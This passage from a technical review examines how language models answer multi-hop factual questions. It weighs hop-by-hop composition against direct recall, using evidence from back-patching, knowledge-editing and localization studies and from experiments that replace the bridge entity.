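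Liu and colleagues also read only two positions. MQuAKE contains questions such as "What is the capital of the country where Sven Väth is a citizen?", in which the description of the bridge entity continues after the subject. The model may identify Germany at "citizen", which lies between the two positions. Longer questions probably leave more such positions unread.

The choice of questions may also matter. Liu and colleagues did not use the truncated prompts that Biran and colleagues used to screen out shortcuts, so their sample may include more questions that the model answered by association. This problem could grow with the number of hops. Among questions whose single hops it knew, Llama 3 8B answered 59% of those with two hops but only 41% of those with four. If the model often runs out of layers when it reasons hop by hop through four-hop questions, a larger share of its correct answers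 to them will have come from some other method. The inversion would then be real, but we could learn little from it about how the model composes facts when it does.

### Broad recall and late selection

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by proposing that shallow layers recall facts about all the hops and later attention layers extract the answer. They call this probabilistic recall and extraction. The words "capital", "country" and "spouse" may together make Tokyo somewhat likely at the last position before the model has identified Lennon.

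On this view, the probability of the answer is a sum over several routes. Leaving out all but the two main ones, for a question with $n$ hops it is

$$P(\text{answer}) \approx w_{\text{hop}} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i + w_{\text{direct}}\, q$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of completing hop $i$ given the entity before it, $q$ is the probability of recalling the answer directly, and the weights are the probabilities that the model takes each route. Suppose the hop-by-hop route has a weight of 0.6 and succeeds with probability 0.8 at each hop, while the direct route has a weight of 0.4 and succeeds with probability 0.3. For two hops, the total is $0.6 \times 0.64 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.50$, and the direct route contributes 24% of it. For four hops, the total falls to about 0.37 and the direct route's share rises to 33%, so direct recall matters more in longer questions even if it becomes no more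 accurate.

This changes the interpretation of several earlier results. Biran and colleagues took their attention knockout results as evidence that information about the bridge entity moves to the last position. Liu and colleagues reply that blocking attention in shallow layers would also reduce the recall of later-hop entities there. They argue that back-patching restores missing recall and need not return Lennon's representation to the layer that stores his marriage. Written reasoning helps because each name the model writes becomes context for further recall.

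This account is harder to refute than the hop-by-hop account because it reduces to that account when $w_{\text{direct}}$ is zero. It can therefore fit almost any result unless someone measures the weights separately.

It also requires the early readings to influence the answer, and the evidence for that is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from a run with a noisy subject. In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations at the last few positions reduced the probability of the correct answer more than replacing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect at the last few positions was much weaker than at the subject. The early states near the end of the question therefore seem to matter less in Llama 3 8B, the model where the inversion is clearest.

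Even in GPT-J, the test doesn't show that the shallow states contain the answer. The noise affected only the subject, so the replaced states must have carried something about the subject that the model needed. That could be a partial representation of the bridge entity as easily as an early prediction of the answer.

### Whether the best place to intervene is the place that failed

Both readings of back-patching assume that where the model performs each hop can be inferred from the layers where a repair works. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested a similar assumption for single facts and found little support for it.

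They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, such as the location of the Space Needle, and traced each one through the network. First they added noise to the subject so that the model lost the answer. Then they restored the MLP representations in five neighbouring layers from a normal run and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. Finally, they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one of nine layers at a time. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best at layers with a large recovery.

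At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, layer choice explained much less, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

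They suggest that information accumulates over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what several others have contributed. A given fact could be stored in many layers and happens to be stored in some of them. On this explanation, editing shows where an intervention can change the information, which is a different matter from where tracing finds it.

CREME worked best at the layers that Li and colleagues had located, but this is not necessarily a counterexample to Hase and colleagues' finding. Li and colleagues compared averages over many questions, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Averages can be useful even when individual traces are not. For instance, Hase and colleagues note that tracing had pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens.

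*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the same rough agreement in models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the MLPs in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, and edits were strongest in a similar range. The two ranges overlapped but were not identical, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

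Inferring a location from a successful edit is weaker still. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best separated true from false answers. When they shifted each head's output by a fixed vector, these heads did far better than random ones. But when they trained the best possible change for each set, random heads often did just as well, and both sets did nearly as well as training the output matrices of every head. They then trained changes to 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these heads were each enough on their own, though none of the five had separated true from false answers well.

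A repair is therefore weaker evidence of which layers do which hop the more freely it can adapt to the layer where it acts. Back attention trains new matrices at its chosen layer, so its success at layer 6 doesn't show that anything was wrong there. Its steady decline in accuracy at higher layers is more informative, because training could not make up for the missing depth. Memory injection and back-patching insert vectors that nobody has trained to produce the answer, but back-patching gains a similar freedom when researchers search hundreds of layer pairs for each question.

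Other replies defend localization but distinguish between ways of doing it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing effects on the output tends to find the components that put an answer into the required format. Editing those components can fail when the question takes another form. Edits to the components that look up the fact held up better, including against attempts to retrain the old fact. This matters for two-hop repairs because a trace would mark both the layer that retrieves Lennon's marriage and the layer that prepares "Yoko Ono" for output as important. Only repairing the retrieval layer would help with another question about Lennon.

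*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports a less hopeful result for AI agents. The study trained five families of models on human corrections of their mistakes. In a Qwen model, training only layers 24 to 31, which the researchers had located by causal tests, met their criteria with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. They had predicted that they could tell from the depth of the causal peak which families such local training would work in, but the prediction failed.

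### What happens when the bridge entity changes

A more direct way to compare the two accounts is to replace the bridge entity and see whether the answer changes to match. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified features (patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) for Texas, which the prompt didn't mention. When they replaced these with the features of another state, the model named that state's capital instead of Austin.

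This would be hard to explain if the model had simply associated Dallas with Austin, since "Dallas" was still in the prompt. Yao and colleagues got a similar result in two open models when they replaced France with China in questions about currencies. These experiments show that later computation uses the bridge entity, which a Patchscopes reading can't show.

The repairs don't show that the bridge entity is the only route to the answer. A strong replacement may mask a weaker association that would otherwise have contributed. The new entity's representation may also already encode its capital or currency, so the model would not have to look it up. To rule this out, the researchers could take the replacement from an early layer, where the new entity is readable but its capital is not.

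The same experiment on longer questions would distinguish the accounts better. If the model works strictly hop by hop, replacing Lennon with Springsteen at "Imagine" should change every later step, and the model should answer the four-hop question with Washington, D.C. instead of Tokyo. If the model relies heavily on direct recall, "Tokyo" should keep much of its probability, and more in four-hop questions than in two-hop ones. Removing the first fact altogether should have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after losing the first fact, which suggests at least some direct recall.

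If back-patching works by returning Lennon's representation to the layers that store his marriage, the highest target layer that still works (the cutoff) should depend on the second fact. Questions that reach Lennon through "Imagine" and through "Jealous Guy" should share a cutoff when they ask about his wife, and may have a different one when they ask about his birthplace. If back-patching works by enriching shallow recall in general, the cutoff should depend much less on which fact the question needs. The published heat-maps pool all questions, so they can't test this, but the individual results behind them could.
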